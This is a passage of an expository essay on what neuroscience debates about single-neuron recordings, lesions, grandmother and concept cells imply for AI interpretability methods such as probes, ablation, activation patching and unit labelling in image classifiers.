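# What single-neuron recording and lesion debates in neuroscience imply for AI interpretability

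## What do neuroscientists and AI interpretability researchers measure?

Neuroscience is the study of the brain and nervous system. AI interpretability is the study of what happens inside artificial neural networks, the systems behind current language models and image classifiers, and how that activity produces their outputs. Engineers write a training procedure that automatically adjusts a network's millions or billions of numbers, rather than writing the finished program themselves. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how the models learn but not what they learn.

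Researchers in both fields therefore study systems with very many simple parts and no guide to what each part does, and they run much the same experiments. Neuroscientists began more than a century earlier and have argued for most of that time about what the experiments can establish.

### Brain cells and artificial units

A brain cell, or neuron, receives chemical signals from other cells at junctions called synapses. These signals raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the cell produces a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels down its output fibre to other cells. A cell's spikes look nearly alike, so researchers mostly count them and report a firing rate in spikes per second.

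An artificial unit is a much simpler thing. It multiplies each of its input numbers x₁, x₂, … by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice of f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The output a is the unit's activation. A layer is a set of units that operate in parallel, usually on the outputs of the previous layer. In convolutional networks, a standard design for images, the network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, and researchers usually treat the resulting grid of numbers (a feature map) as a single unit.

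Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each token.

The residual stream is a running list of numbers for each token. Each component takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream equals the token's initial encoding plus the outputs of all earlier components.

An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the others, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the residual stream.

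MLP neurons are weighted-sum units like those described above, grouped in blocks called multilayer perceptrons. A block processes each token separately, and a second set of weights turns its neurons' activations into an update to the stream.

Vision transformers work the same way, with small patches of an image in place of words.

### Three experiments on a face cell

Researchers can do three kinds of things with a neuron that fires more when a person or animal sees a face, or with a unit in a vision network that activates more for pictures of faces.

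Researchers can record the activity of a single neuron or artificial unit while the system processes different inputs. In a brain, this takes a very fine wire close to the cell; in an artificial network, the researcher can read the unit's activation directly. Researchers usually use these recordings to measure selectivity, which is how much more strongly the cell or unit responds to some inputs than to others. *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease in single neuron responses in human association cortex* reports recordings from two people who watched six pictures a second, with faces appearing 1.2 times a second. If a neuron tracks the faces in particular, its firing has a rhythm at 1.2 cycles a second. This rhythm appeared in 51 of 52 visually responsive neurons in one person and 110 of 127 in the other. These proportions are strikingly high,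 but the recordings came from a region where face responses were expected. They also don't show which features of a face drive the neurons or what the rest of the brain does with their spikes.

Researchers can next test what happens without the cell. Neuroscientists call damaging or silencing part of the brain a lesion. Single cells are hard to silence, so experimenters usually silence a whole patch of tissue. Sadagopan, Zarco and Freiwald (2017), in *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, trained two macaques to find a target among 24 objects on a touchscreen. The target was a human face, a monkey's body or a shoe. The experimenters then injected a drug that silences neurons into a small region full of face-selective cells. Face detection fell by about 11 per cent, while detection of bodies and shoes did not fall significantly. Performance returned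 to normal in recovery sessions a day or two later, and injections just outside the patch had no significant effect. So the patch contributes to finding faces. But the monkeys could still find most of them. The experimenters had silenced only one of twelve such patches in the temporal lobes, and the deficit shrank by about one percentage point with each further session, perhaps because the animals learned to rely on the other hemisphere.

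Ablation is the artificial counterpart of a lesion. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the common versions, in which researchers replace a component's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input, or add random noise to it. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that silencing a vision network's face-selective units impaired its recognition more for the kinds of images to which those units responded more strongly (a correlation of −0.61).

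Finally, researchers can analyse many cells together. Suppose one face cell fires strongly to Anna and Ben, and another to Ben and Carla. Neither cell alone identifies a person, but together they distinguish all three, because only Ben drives both cells, and Anna and Carla each drive a different one. With hundreds of cells, nobody can spot such patterns by eye, so researchers train a decoder, a simple statistical classifier that predicts who was in the picture from the activity of all the cells. They then test it on trials that weren't used in training. If the decoder succeeds, the cells jointly carry information about who is in the picture, even if no single cell identifies anyone. In work on artificial networks, this kind of classifier is called a probe.

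### Responding, being decodable and being used

Three claims about the face cell are easy to confuse. The first is that it responds to faces, meaning that its activity differs depending on whether a face is in view. The second is that the presence of a face is decodable from it, so an observer could work out whether there was a face from the cell's activity alone. The third is that the system uses the cell to handle faces, meaning that changing the cell's activity would change what the brain or the network then does about them.

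Researchers apply the word "represents" to all of these. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) gave 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers short descriptions of neurons and brain areas that respond to faces, and asked which verbs fitted. The respondents were unsure what sort of brain activity counts as representing something, and they preferred plainly causal words such as "responding".

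Some of the confusion clears up with a little information theory. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, write s for the feature of interest and r for the neural response. The entropy H of a variable measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is. The mutual information I(s;r) is the amount by which knowing one of the two reduces uncertainty about the other. They then define

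sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)  and  specificity = I(s;r) / H(r).

Sensitivity is how well one can infer the feature from the response, which is roughly what a decoder measures. Specificity is the share of the response's variation that the feature accounts for. Suppose half the pictures in a test show faces and half show objects, and half of each are bright. A cell fires at 5 spikes per second for dim objects, 10 for bright objects, 20 for dim faces and 40 for bright faces. Whether a picture shows a face is one bit of information, the firing rate is two bits, and they share one bit. The cell's sensitivity to faces is therefore 1, the maximum, but its specificity is only ½, because brightness drives the other half of the variation. An observer could detect faces from this cell without error, but it would still be odd to describe it as a cell for faces and nothing else.

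Both quantities also depend on what the experimenter thought to vary. Pohl and colleagues give the example of an experimenter who looks for a neural response to ripeness using apples that are red when ripe and green when unripe. A response to colour alone will look like a response to ripeness until the experimenter tests apples that are green when ripe. Face experiments have the same problem with features that tend to accompany faces, such as round outlines.

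Decodability is also limited as evidence because information about the original input cannot increase along a causal chain. The retina must therefore hold at least as much information about whether a picture contains a face as any cortical cell further along. A powerful enough decoder could in principle detect faces from retinal activity, and Pohl and colleagues note that researchers can already decode object category from early visual areas. Later areas make this information easier to use by separating an object's category from its position and lighting.

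Neither a neuron's response nor a successful decoder shows that the brain uses the activity. Activity might spread from a face area into a neighbouring area that plays no part in handling faces, and a decoder trained on the neighbouring area would still do well. Whether the brain uses the activity is a causal question, so the best evidence comes from changing the activity while keeping the picture and the task the same. The experiment that silenced the face patch did this. Researchers can also add activity. In earlier work, Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated monkey neurons that respond most strongly to one direction of motion, which made the animals more likely to report seeing motion in that direction.

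In artificial networks, researchers can measure whether information is decodable at a given place and whether the network uses it there, and the two results can differ. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a twelve-layer vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes until it made no errors. At each layer, they trained probes to predict the total count from the activation of a single image patch, meaning the numbers the network holds for that patch. They also used activation patching at each layer. They ran the network on an image with two shapes and on a copy with one shape deleted, moved one patch's activation from the first run into the second, and checked whether the answer changed from one to two.

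In the final layers, the probes could predict the count from a patch containing a shape more than 90 per cent of the time, but transplanting that patch did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse on these patches, yet a transplant flipped the answer, even when the patch came from the shape that both images had in common. The network also keeps a summary token, from which it produces its answer. Probes could decode the count from that token with over 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but transplanting it had an effect only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the middle layers are still moving the count from the patches into the summary token, and that by the final layers the transfer is over and the count left in the patches is no longer used.

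The network is small, its task is artificial, and the patching tests used twenty image pairs, but the results are enough to show that neither property guarantees the other. Research on language models supports the same conclusion. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the information that a probe had found in a model and then measured the model's behaviour. The probe's performance was a poor guide to how much the information mattered. This is a practical problem because developers would like to use probes as alarms. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe that detects deceptive reasoning, and they think targeted interventions are still needed to find out whether the detection is a false alarm.

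### From Broca to language models

The study of damage is the oldest of these methods. In *Loss of Speech, Chronic Softening and Partial Destruction* (1861), the French surgeon Paul Broca described a man who had been without speech for 21 years and answered every question with "tan", usually said twice. The man could move his tongue freely and seemed to understand nearly everything. After his death, Broca found a cavity the size of a hen's egg in the left side of his brain, with the oldest damage in the frontal lobe, and concluded that this damage had caused the loss of speech. *Broca's aphasiacs* (2009) reports that a second patient with similar damage followed a few months later. Broca drew his conclusion about what this part of the brain is used for without measuring any brain activity. Later researchers added many conditions to this kind of inference.

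Recording from single cells in the visual cortex came a century later. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had been showing spots of light to anaesthetised cats with little success when, in 1958, a cell "went off like a machine gun" as they moved a slide into place, in Hubel's words, quoted in *The life of the cortical column*. They found that such cells respond best to lines at a particular angle. *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) describes 303 cells. They mapped each cell's receptive field, the region of the retina (or of the visual scene) where light can influence the cell's firing. In 233 of the cells, the field had separate side-by-side regions where light raised or lowered the firing rate. A narrow slit of light at the right angle was often the most effective stimulus, and turning it by more than five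 or ten degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it.

In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow built a theory of perception on findings like these about what cells respond to. He set out five "dogmas", which he offered as a neuron doctrine for psychology. First, to understand the nervous system, one should look at single cells and their interactions, and at nothing larger or smaller. Second, sensory systems represent the world as completely as they can with as few active cells as possible. Third, experience helps to match cells to the patterns that matter. Fourth, perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level cells, each of which stands for something about as complex as what a word stands for. Fifth, the faster such a cell fires, the more certain it is that its pattern is present. These claims go far beyond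 the finding that cells respond to slits of light. They stop short of the notorious "grandmother cell", a single cell for a single person, but they encouraged people to look for cells with nameable meanings.

According to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), neuroscientists focused on single, clearly tuned neurons partly because their recording technology was limited.

Research on artificial networks followed a similar path, but faster and not quite in the same order. The early entries in the survey by Barez and colleagues are Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 demonstration that networks can learn to spread a concept over several units, and Jeffrey Elman's 1991 analysis of a whole layer's activity as a network worked through a sentence. Interest in single units revived with deep learning. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus visualised what the parts of an image classifier respond to.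 They found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in later ones, similar to what Hubel and Wiesel's successors had described in the visual cortex. A year later, Karpathy and colleagues found units in language networks that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line. Probes became popular between 2016 and 2019. Since then, many researchers have moved from studying single units to studying patterns across many of them. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares this shift to the one neuroscientists made once they could record from many cells at a time.

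AI interpretability researchers have borrowed methods from neuroscience, so we might expect the arguments about those methods to apply to their work too. Neuroscientists have seldom been able to settle these arguments because they have no independent account of how a brain works to check their answers against. That is why two of them once tried their standard methods on a microprocessor. In an artificial network, by contrast, researchers can read every unit, repeat a run exactly and undo any damage they do. The question is which of neuroscience's warnings about recordings, lesions and population analyses still apply to such a network, and which were only about the difficulty of working on brains.

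## Does the brain have cells that stand for a single person or thing?

The cells that Hubel and Wiesel studied respond to lines and edges, but people recognise whole objects and faces. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski suggested that if cells at each stage of the visual system combine the outputs of simpler cells at the stage before, the process could continue until single cells responded to a whole familiar face or object. He called these gnostic neurons, from the Greek word for knowledge. He also pointed to patients who could no longer recognise certain kinds of things after brain damage, and supposed that the damage had destroyed the area containing the relevant cells. Charles Gross and colleagues soon found cells in the temporal lobes of monkeys that responded to faces, much as Konorski had predicted. But these cells typically responded to several different faces, so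 a single cell could not identify an individual.

The better-known name, "grandmother cell", comes from a joke. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces it to a 1969 lecture by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin about a fictional Russian brain surgeon. The surgeon removes the brain cells that encode a man's difficult mother, then moves on to grandmother cells. In the version told in Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* (2013), the surgeon has to remove several thousand cells, and Lettvin's serious point was that as few as 18,000 neurons might underlie someone's idea of a relative.

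### What "grandmother cell" can mean

The strictest version of the hypothesis is that exactly one cell stands for each person or thing. The neuroscientists Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and Christof Koch reject it in their Scientific American article for two reasons. First, an experimenter who samples a few dozen cells out of billions has almost no chance of finding the only one for a given person, so anyone who finds such a cell should assume there are many more. Second, if the only cell died, all memory of the person would be lost.

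Konorski and Lettvin both assumed that the brain has duplicate grandmother cells. In their view, thousands of cells might stand for your grandmother and nothing else, so the death of one would hardly matter. This duplicate-cell hypothesis is the version that serious defenders of grandmother cells hold.

People also use "grandmother cell" loosely for any cell that responds to very few things. Such a cell might respond to your grandmother and 49 other people and objects. Neuroscientists call this sparse coding, and it is a matter of degree. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) measures it with a number *a*, the fraction of the things a person knows that a cell responds to. If someone knows 10,000 things, a true grandmother cell has *a* = 1/10,000. In a fully distributed code, where each cell responds to half of everything, *a* = 1/2.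 A cell that responds to 50 things (*a* = 0.005) is very selective, but its firing alone would not tell an observer which of the 50 was in view.

### The Jennifer Aniston cell

Doctors sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight such patients for *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is critical for forming new memories. Over 21 sessions, the researchers obtained 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and 650 from small clusters of neurons whose spikes they could not tell apart.

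In the morning, the researchers showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some chosen after an interview with the patient. For each picture that made at least one cell respond, they later showed three to eight different pictures of the same person or thing. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time. They counted a cell as responding if, between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared, it fired at least two spikes and its firing exceeded its usual level by five standard deviations.

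By this standard, 132 of the 993 signals responded to at least one picture, and on average these responded to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures. The researchers then tested each signal for invariance, meaning that it responded to different pictures of the same person. They calculated the area under a curve that plots hits (responses to pictures of the person) against false alarms (responses to other pictures) as the threshold for a response changes. An area of 1 means that every picture of the person evoked more spikes than every other picture, and an area of 0.5 is expected by chance. They repeated the calculation for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures, and called a signal invariant if the area for the person's pictures was larger than all 99 of the others. The 51 signals that passed had a median area of 0.94, and 30 of them came from single neurons.

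The most famous of these cells was in one patient's left hippocampus. It fired about five spikes in response to each of seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and was nearly silent for most of the other 80 pictures, giving an area under the ROC curve of 1.00. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, which have no shape or colour in common that could explain the response. Neuroscientists now call such cells concept cells.

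Quian Quiroga and colleagues, who found the Aniston cell, did not think it was a grandmother cell, although it is the usual example of one. They called a cell invariant if it responded "mainly, albeit not necessarily uniquely" to one person or thing. Eight of their 51 invariant signals responded to two different people or things. They also reasoned that if each cell responded to only one of the thousands of people and things a patient knows, they would have been very lucky to include that one in a set of about a hundred pictures. They found such pictures easily, which suggested that each cell responded to several people or things.

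The next day they showed the same patient more pictures related to Aniston, and the cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. According to the Scientific American article, one other cell responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda from *Star Wars*, another to two basketball players, and another to Quian Quiroga and several colleagues who had been working with the patient. Experience can create such pairings quite quickly. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (Kubska and Kamiński, 2021) describes an experiment in which Ison and colleagues found cells that responded to one picture, then showed the patient that picture combined with another, for example an actress the cell responded to in front of the Eiffel Tower. After several viewings, cells began to respond to the tower as well.

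A defender of grandmother cells can reply that the Aniston cell stands for a broader concept, perhaps the blonde women in *Friends*. Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch say the argument then becomes one about words, but I think the problem is worse. If any list of responses can count as a single concept once we have seen it, no list could refute the hypothesis. The defender would have to use the broader concept to predict which other pictures the cell will respond to. One cell described by Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both played opponents in the *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. "Characters in *Rocky*" would have been a reasonable guess, but it would have wrongly predicted a response to Stallone.

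### Why a hundred pictures are too few

Suppose that someone knows 10,000 people, places and things, and that a cell responds to 0.5 per cent of them, or 50. An experimenter shows 100 of the 10,000, chosen at random. The chance that the cell responds to none of them is

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

and the chance that it responds to exactly one is

100 × 0.005 × 0.995⁹⁹ ≈ 0.30.

The cell therefore has about a 39 per cent chance of responding to at least one picture. When it does, it responds to exactly one about 77 per cent of the time (0.30 divided by 0.39). So when an experimenter notices a cell that responds to 50 things, it will usually look just like a grandmother cell.

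True grandmother cells, which respond to only one thing, are very hard to detect. If a cell responds to only one of 10,000 things, there is a 1 per cent chance that thing is among the 100 pictures. If the brain contained equal numbers of one-thing cells and 50-thing cells, about thirty 50-thing cells would respond to exactly one picture for every one-thing cell that did. Such a response would be as likely as not to come from a grandmother cell only if one-thing cells outnumbered 50-thing cells by about thirty to one.

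If a cell responds to 50 things, the experimenter would need to show about 600 more pictures, each of something different, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a second thing it responds to. That would take more than six screening sessions like those in 2005, and a cell that responded to none of the new pictures could still respond to one of the 9,300 things not yet shown.

Waydo and colleagues estimated the sparseness, *a*, which is the fraction of neurons that respond to a given picture, using 1,425 signals from 34 sessions with eleven patients. They first assumed that every value of *a* was equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each value given the number of pictures that evoked a response. The mean estimate was 0.54 per cent, and they concluded that the true value most likely lies between 0.2 and 1 per cent. The medial temporal lobes contain roughly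 a billion neurons, so at 0.54 per cent a typical picture would activate about five million of them. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each cell would respond to about 50 to 150 of them.

They treat this as an upper bound because electrodes tend to miss cells that stay silent, and because the pictures showed things the patients knew well, which may evoke more responses than less familiar things. For grandmother cells to be typical, *a* would have to be about fifty times lower than the mean estimate. If a person knows 10,000 things, the average cell responds to just one of them when *a* is 0.01 per cent, which works out to 100,000 cells per thing. The Scientific American article starts from a rounder figure of at most a million cells per concept and suggests that the true number could be 10 or 100 times smaller. Either of those smaller numbers would leave enough cells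 for every concept to have its own set. The estimate is therefore evidence against the duplicate-cell hypothesis but does not rule it out.

Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, argue that the 2005 recordings fit grandmother cells well. Waydo and colleagues had assumed that all cells share one value of *a*. Collins and Jin allow for two populations and find that fewer than 5 per cent of the detected cells need to belong to the population with broader responses. The rest could be far more selective. If silent cells are included, and there may be about thirty for every reported cell, the selective population could cover 100,000 categories or more.

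The original analysis gives some reason to think that a single value of *a* is too simple. Waydo and colleagues' model predicted about 16 responsive signals in a typical session, but the recordings had about eight, even though nearly as many pictures evoked a response as predicted. This would happen if a few cells responded to more things than average and most to fewer, but showing several pictures of the same person in one session would have much the same effect. Still, Collins and Jin's argument depends heavily on cells that nobody has seen respond to anything. Some of these may respond to something the experimenters never showed, and others may do a different job altogether.

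### Responding to one thing and coding for one thing

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that single-cell recordings support localist codes and that researchers had dismissed grandmother cells too soon. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, agrees and quotes Bowers's definition, in which each neuron codes for one familiar item and plays no direct part in representing any other. Bowers distinguishes what a neuron codes for from what it responds to, so a cell that codes for your grandmother might also fire weakly for a woman who looks like her.

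Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), accept this distinction but think it undermines Bowers's evidence. Their example is an early computer model of reading that McClelland built with David Rumelhart, which has separate layers of units for pen strokes, letters and words. If someone deletes the unit for "time", the model no longer treats "time" as a word, so its knowledge of that word is in one place. Yet word units also become partly active for similar words. The input "blur", for example, partly activates the unit for "blue". Activity is therefore a poor guide to where knowledge lies, because a localist system can produce overlapping activity. Plaut and McClelland add that selective activity in a few tested cells does not show that knowledge is local either. They mention a monkey study in which one cell out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces,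 but it is unknown how that cell would have responded to faces outside the test set.

They also corrected Bowers, who had suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli in the published estimate might all be pictures of one person. If each cell responded to only one thing, *a* would equal one divided by the number of things the person knows. An *a* of at least 0.2 per cent would then mean that people know at most 500 things, which is far too few.

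Their deeper objection concerns what counts as one thing. A grandmother is an easy case, but a slice of toast is harder, because people eat each slice once and still recognise the next one as toast. A cell for toast in general would not distinguish white from brown or buttered from plain, and people sometimes need those distinctions. Separate cells for every slice ever eaten would solve this, but recognising a new slice would then depend on many of those cells together, so the code would no longer be localist.

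I find this convincing against a localist theory of all recognition, but less so against one that covers only familiar people and places. Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, insists that the theory was always about familiar items. *Researchers keep rejecting grandmother cells* similarly objects that the main evidence against such cells comes from studies that failed to find neurons selective for unfamiliar stimuli. That criticism of those studies is fair, but the patients in the 2005 study were mostly looking at celebrities and landmarks, and some cells still responded to more than one. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because only two of the eight signals that responded to two people or things came from single neurons. The other six could have mixed the spikes of cells with different preferences. The Kudrow and Yoda responses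 are better evidence, as long as we don't redefine the concept to fit them.

Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman also replied to Bowers, stressing that these cells often respond to more than one thing and that nobody can test a cell on everything. More recordings could narrow this disagreement, but recordings alone cannot establish what a cell codes for in Bowers's sense. Testing that would require silencing all the cells that supposedly stand for one person, as in Lettvin's joke, and checking whether the patient lost the concept of that person and nobody else. No doctor could justify doing this to a patient.

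In 1953 a surgeon treated the epilepsy of a patient known as H.M. by removing the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of his brain. Afterwards H.M. could no longer form lasting new memories, but he still recognised people he had known before. Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch therefore doubt that the Aniston cell was necessary for recognising her, and think it helped to form new memories about her instead. If they are right, even a cell in this region that responded only to someone's grandmother would not be a grandmother cell in the sense of a cell that person uses to recognise her.

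### Disagreements about words

Some of the remaining disagreement is about definitions, so more data would not settle it. Roy counts cells that respond to a whole category, such as animals or houses, as grandmother cells, because they too represent an abstract idea. On that definition grandmother cells certainly exist, but the claim that they exist is much weaker. Roy also cites an experiment by Cerf and colleagues in which patients looked at two overlaid pictures and tried to make one fade by thinking about the other. The firing of four of their own neurons controlled the display, and they succeeded in 596 of 864 trials. This is strong evidence that thought alone can drive these cells, but it does not bear on whether each cell responds to only one person or thing.

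Barwich treats the grandmother cell as an instructive failure. Scientists never agreed whether such a cell should respond only to sight or also to sound and smell, or whether it should respond to a person's own grandmother or to any grandmother. Barwich argues that because the term had no precise meaning, it blurred the difference between several ways the brain might produce a selective response, including sparse coding.

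Roy (2020), in a commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*, replies that concept cells and grandmother cells have the same defining properties, so any argument against one also applies to the other. Roy also argues that a concept cell cannot be part of a population code, because by definition the activity of a single cell in a population code has no meaning of its own. I don't think this follows, because a cell can be informative alone and still be part of a population code. When a cell that responds to 50 of 10,000 things fires, it rules out the other 9,950. If a second cell with an unrelated set of 50 also fires, there will usually be only one thing that both cells respond to, so together they identify it. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, found joint information of this sort in the medial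 temporal lobe, where decoders could identify the category of a new picture from the pattern of activity across cells.

Roy also says that 40 per cent of cells in the medial temporal lobe are abstract in this way. In the 2005 data, 39 per cent of the signals that responded to something were invariant, which is 5 per cent of all 993 signals.

### What newer recordings add

Collins and Jin suggested that a cell that responds to the actor Jackie Chan might be responding to one memory in which he appears. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*. For each session, they chose two people or places that had made different cells respond. They taught nine patients four short stories, two about each person or place. In one, the narrator runs into Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. While the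 patients were learning the stories, 33 of 737 signals responded more strongly to one of the two people or places, and only one of the 33 responded differently depending on the story. When the patients later retold the stories from memory, the researchers could still examine 22 of the signals, and none of them differed between stories. A decoder using all the cells identified the person or place 84 per cent of the time but identified the story no better than chance.

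This result supports the view that concept cells respond to the person rather than the episode. It is notable because cells in the hippocampus of rats and monkeys often change their responses with the setting. Each session involved only two main people or places, so the result gives little evidence of how many others a cell would respond to.

In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 signals from 17 patients who learned a picture story in the evening and then slept. During slow-wave sleep, concept cells for items in the story became active together again, at intervals short enough to strengthen the connections between them, but they did not fire in the order of the story. The cells had already responded to their preferred pictures and names before the patients learned the story. These results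 fit the idea that concept cells supply ready-made elements which the brain links into memories, though the researchers did not silence any cells to see whether memory got worse.

The study's test sets contained at most twelve pictures, too few to show whether most of the selective cells are exclusive. Of the 339 responsive signals, 314 responded to exactly one picture. But with twelve pictures chosen at random, a cell that responds to 50 things would also respond to exactly one about 97 per cent of the time, if it responded at all. Niediek and colleagues note that any of the silent cells might have turned out to be a concept cell if they had shown it the right picture.

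Arruda and Quian Quiroga build on such findings to argue that the hippocampus links concepts sparsely and rather arbitrarily, according to a person's experience, while the outer cortex organises general knowledge into categories. They also question a recent claim that some of these cells respond to people who look alike rather than to people connected in the patient's memory. They suspect that many of the responses in the study behind this claim were false positives, because it showed each picture only once and used a weak criterion for a response, two standard deviations above the usual level. They add that the cells responded after more than 400 milliseconds, which is late for purely visual processing.

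These are reasonable criticisms, although Quian Quiroga has a stake in the answer as one of the discoverers of concept cells. A response to a person's written name is the clearest evidence that a cell isn't just responding to looks, and many selective cells don't respond to the name. In the sleep study, 86 of the 314 signals that responded to one picture also responded to the name. Visual features could still explain the other 228. Experimenters could distinguish the two explanations by showing patients pictures of people who look alike but whom the patients don't associate with each other, and of people whom they closely associate but who look nothing alike.

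## Do artificial networks have units that stand for a single concept?

Researchers looking for a Jennifer Aniston cell in an artificial network can test every unit on every picture they have, instead of choosing a hundred. They still have to turn each unit's long list of activations into a word such as "dog" or "lamp", and they have several ways of doing that.

### How a unit gets its label

The simplest way to test whether a unit stands for a single concept is to look at the inputs that activate it most strongly. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes how Zhou and colleagues did this in 2015 with image classifiers. They took the 60 pictures that activated a unit most and asked people what the pictures showed. If 50 of the 60 showed lamps, the unit scored 50/60, or 0.83, and they called any unit above 0.75 an object detector.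 This method ignores every picture outside the top 60, so a unit could count as a lamp detector even if it responded almost as strongly to hundreds of pictures of something else, or didn't respond to most lamps.

Researchers can also create an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. They start with some image, calculate which small change would raise the unit's activation, make that change and repeat. The result is often uninterpretable noise, so later versions of the method use an image generator to keep the images realistic. The optimised image may still be unlike anything that normally activates the unit.

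People also struggle to name a concept shared by the pictures that most activate a hidden unit (one between the input and the output). Gale and colleagues worked mainly with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. For each unit, they showed volunteers a panel of 100 pictures optimised to activate it strongly, and asked whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. For 59 per cent of the output units, each of which is trained to signal one category, at least four in five volunteers said yes. For units in two hidden layers, the figure was below 5 per cent. Even agreement could be misleading, as volunteers saw dogs in the pictures for one hidden unit whose average activation was highest for photographs of monitors.

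Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts from a list of concepts instead. It uses 60,000 images with maps of exactly which pixels show each of more than a thousand objects, parts, materials, colours and so on. A program compares the region where the unit is active with the region that shows, for example, a bus:

overlap score = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

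A unit that scores above 0.04 gets the label. This cut-off is lenient, because two regions of 100 pixels each need to share only eight pixels to pass it (8/192 ≈ 0.042). The method also cannot find a concept that isn't on the list.

Researchers often ask one language model to describe in a sentence what activates a unit in another. They then check the description by using it to predict the unit's activation on new text. *NeuronScope* (2026), which presents a system for explaining polysemantic units (those that respond to several unrelated things), scores a description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations on text that wasn't used to write it. This is a better test than looking at the examples that activate the unit most, because the description also has to predict when the unit is inactive. But the score depends on which texts the researchers choose, and a single short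 description fits a polysemantic unit poorly.

### The selectivity index

A number can stand in for some of this judgement. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index that neuroscientists use for brain cells:

selectivity = (highest class mean − mean of the other classes) / (highest class mean + mean of the other classes)

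The highest class mean is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most. The index is 0 if the average is the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active for only one class.

Suppose there are 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each, and a unit's activation is 1.0 for every dog picture and for one in ten of the other pictures, and zero for the rest. The two means are 1.0 and 0.1, so the index is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, which is high enough to suggest a fairly good dog detector. But the unit also fires for 99,900 pictures of other things, so only about 1 per cent of the pictures that activate it show dogs.

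The index misses this because it averages the other 999 classes together. For dogs to make up even half of the pictures that activate the unit, it could respond to only one in 999 pictures from the other classes, which would give it an index of 0.998.

A second unit might have an activation of 1.0 for every dog and 0.1 for everything else. Its index is also 0.82, but a threshold of 0.5 would separate the dogs from everything else perfectly. A perfect detector and one that is wrong 99 times in 100 can therefore have the same index. Morcos and colleagues themselves point out another limitation, that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score.

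### Supposed object detectors

Gale and colleagues, who include Jeffrey Bowers, the defender of grandmother cells, compared these measures on the same units. They recorded from 5,210 units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers while the network processed 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly. They found no strictly localist units, which would require every picture of one class to activate the unit more than any picture of any other class. But 1,487 of the 2,239 units they analysed in the last hidden layer scored above 0.9 on the selectivity index.

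One of their examples is a unit with a selectivity index of 0.92. Of the 60 pictures that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies, so it easily passes the test that Zhou and colleagues used. But those 59 were about 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarch pictures in the collection, and 72 others did not activate the unit at all.

A lower threshold catches more monarchs but also many more other pictures. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold that gave the largest gap between the share of monarchs above it and the share of other pictures above it. By their count, more than 99 per cent of the pictures above that threshold were not monarchs. This is the dog example in a real network, because fewer than two in every thousand pictures were monarchs, so they are easily outnumbered even if the unit responds to only a modest share of the rest.

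They found similar results in two newer image classifiers. They picked the units with the highest network dissection scores for buses, and none of these three units reached 0.75 on the top-60 test.

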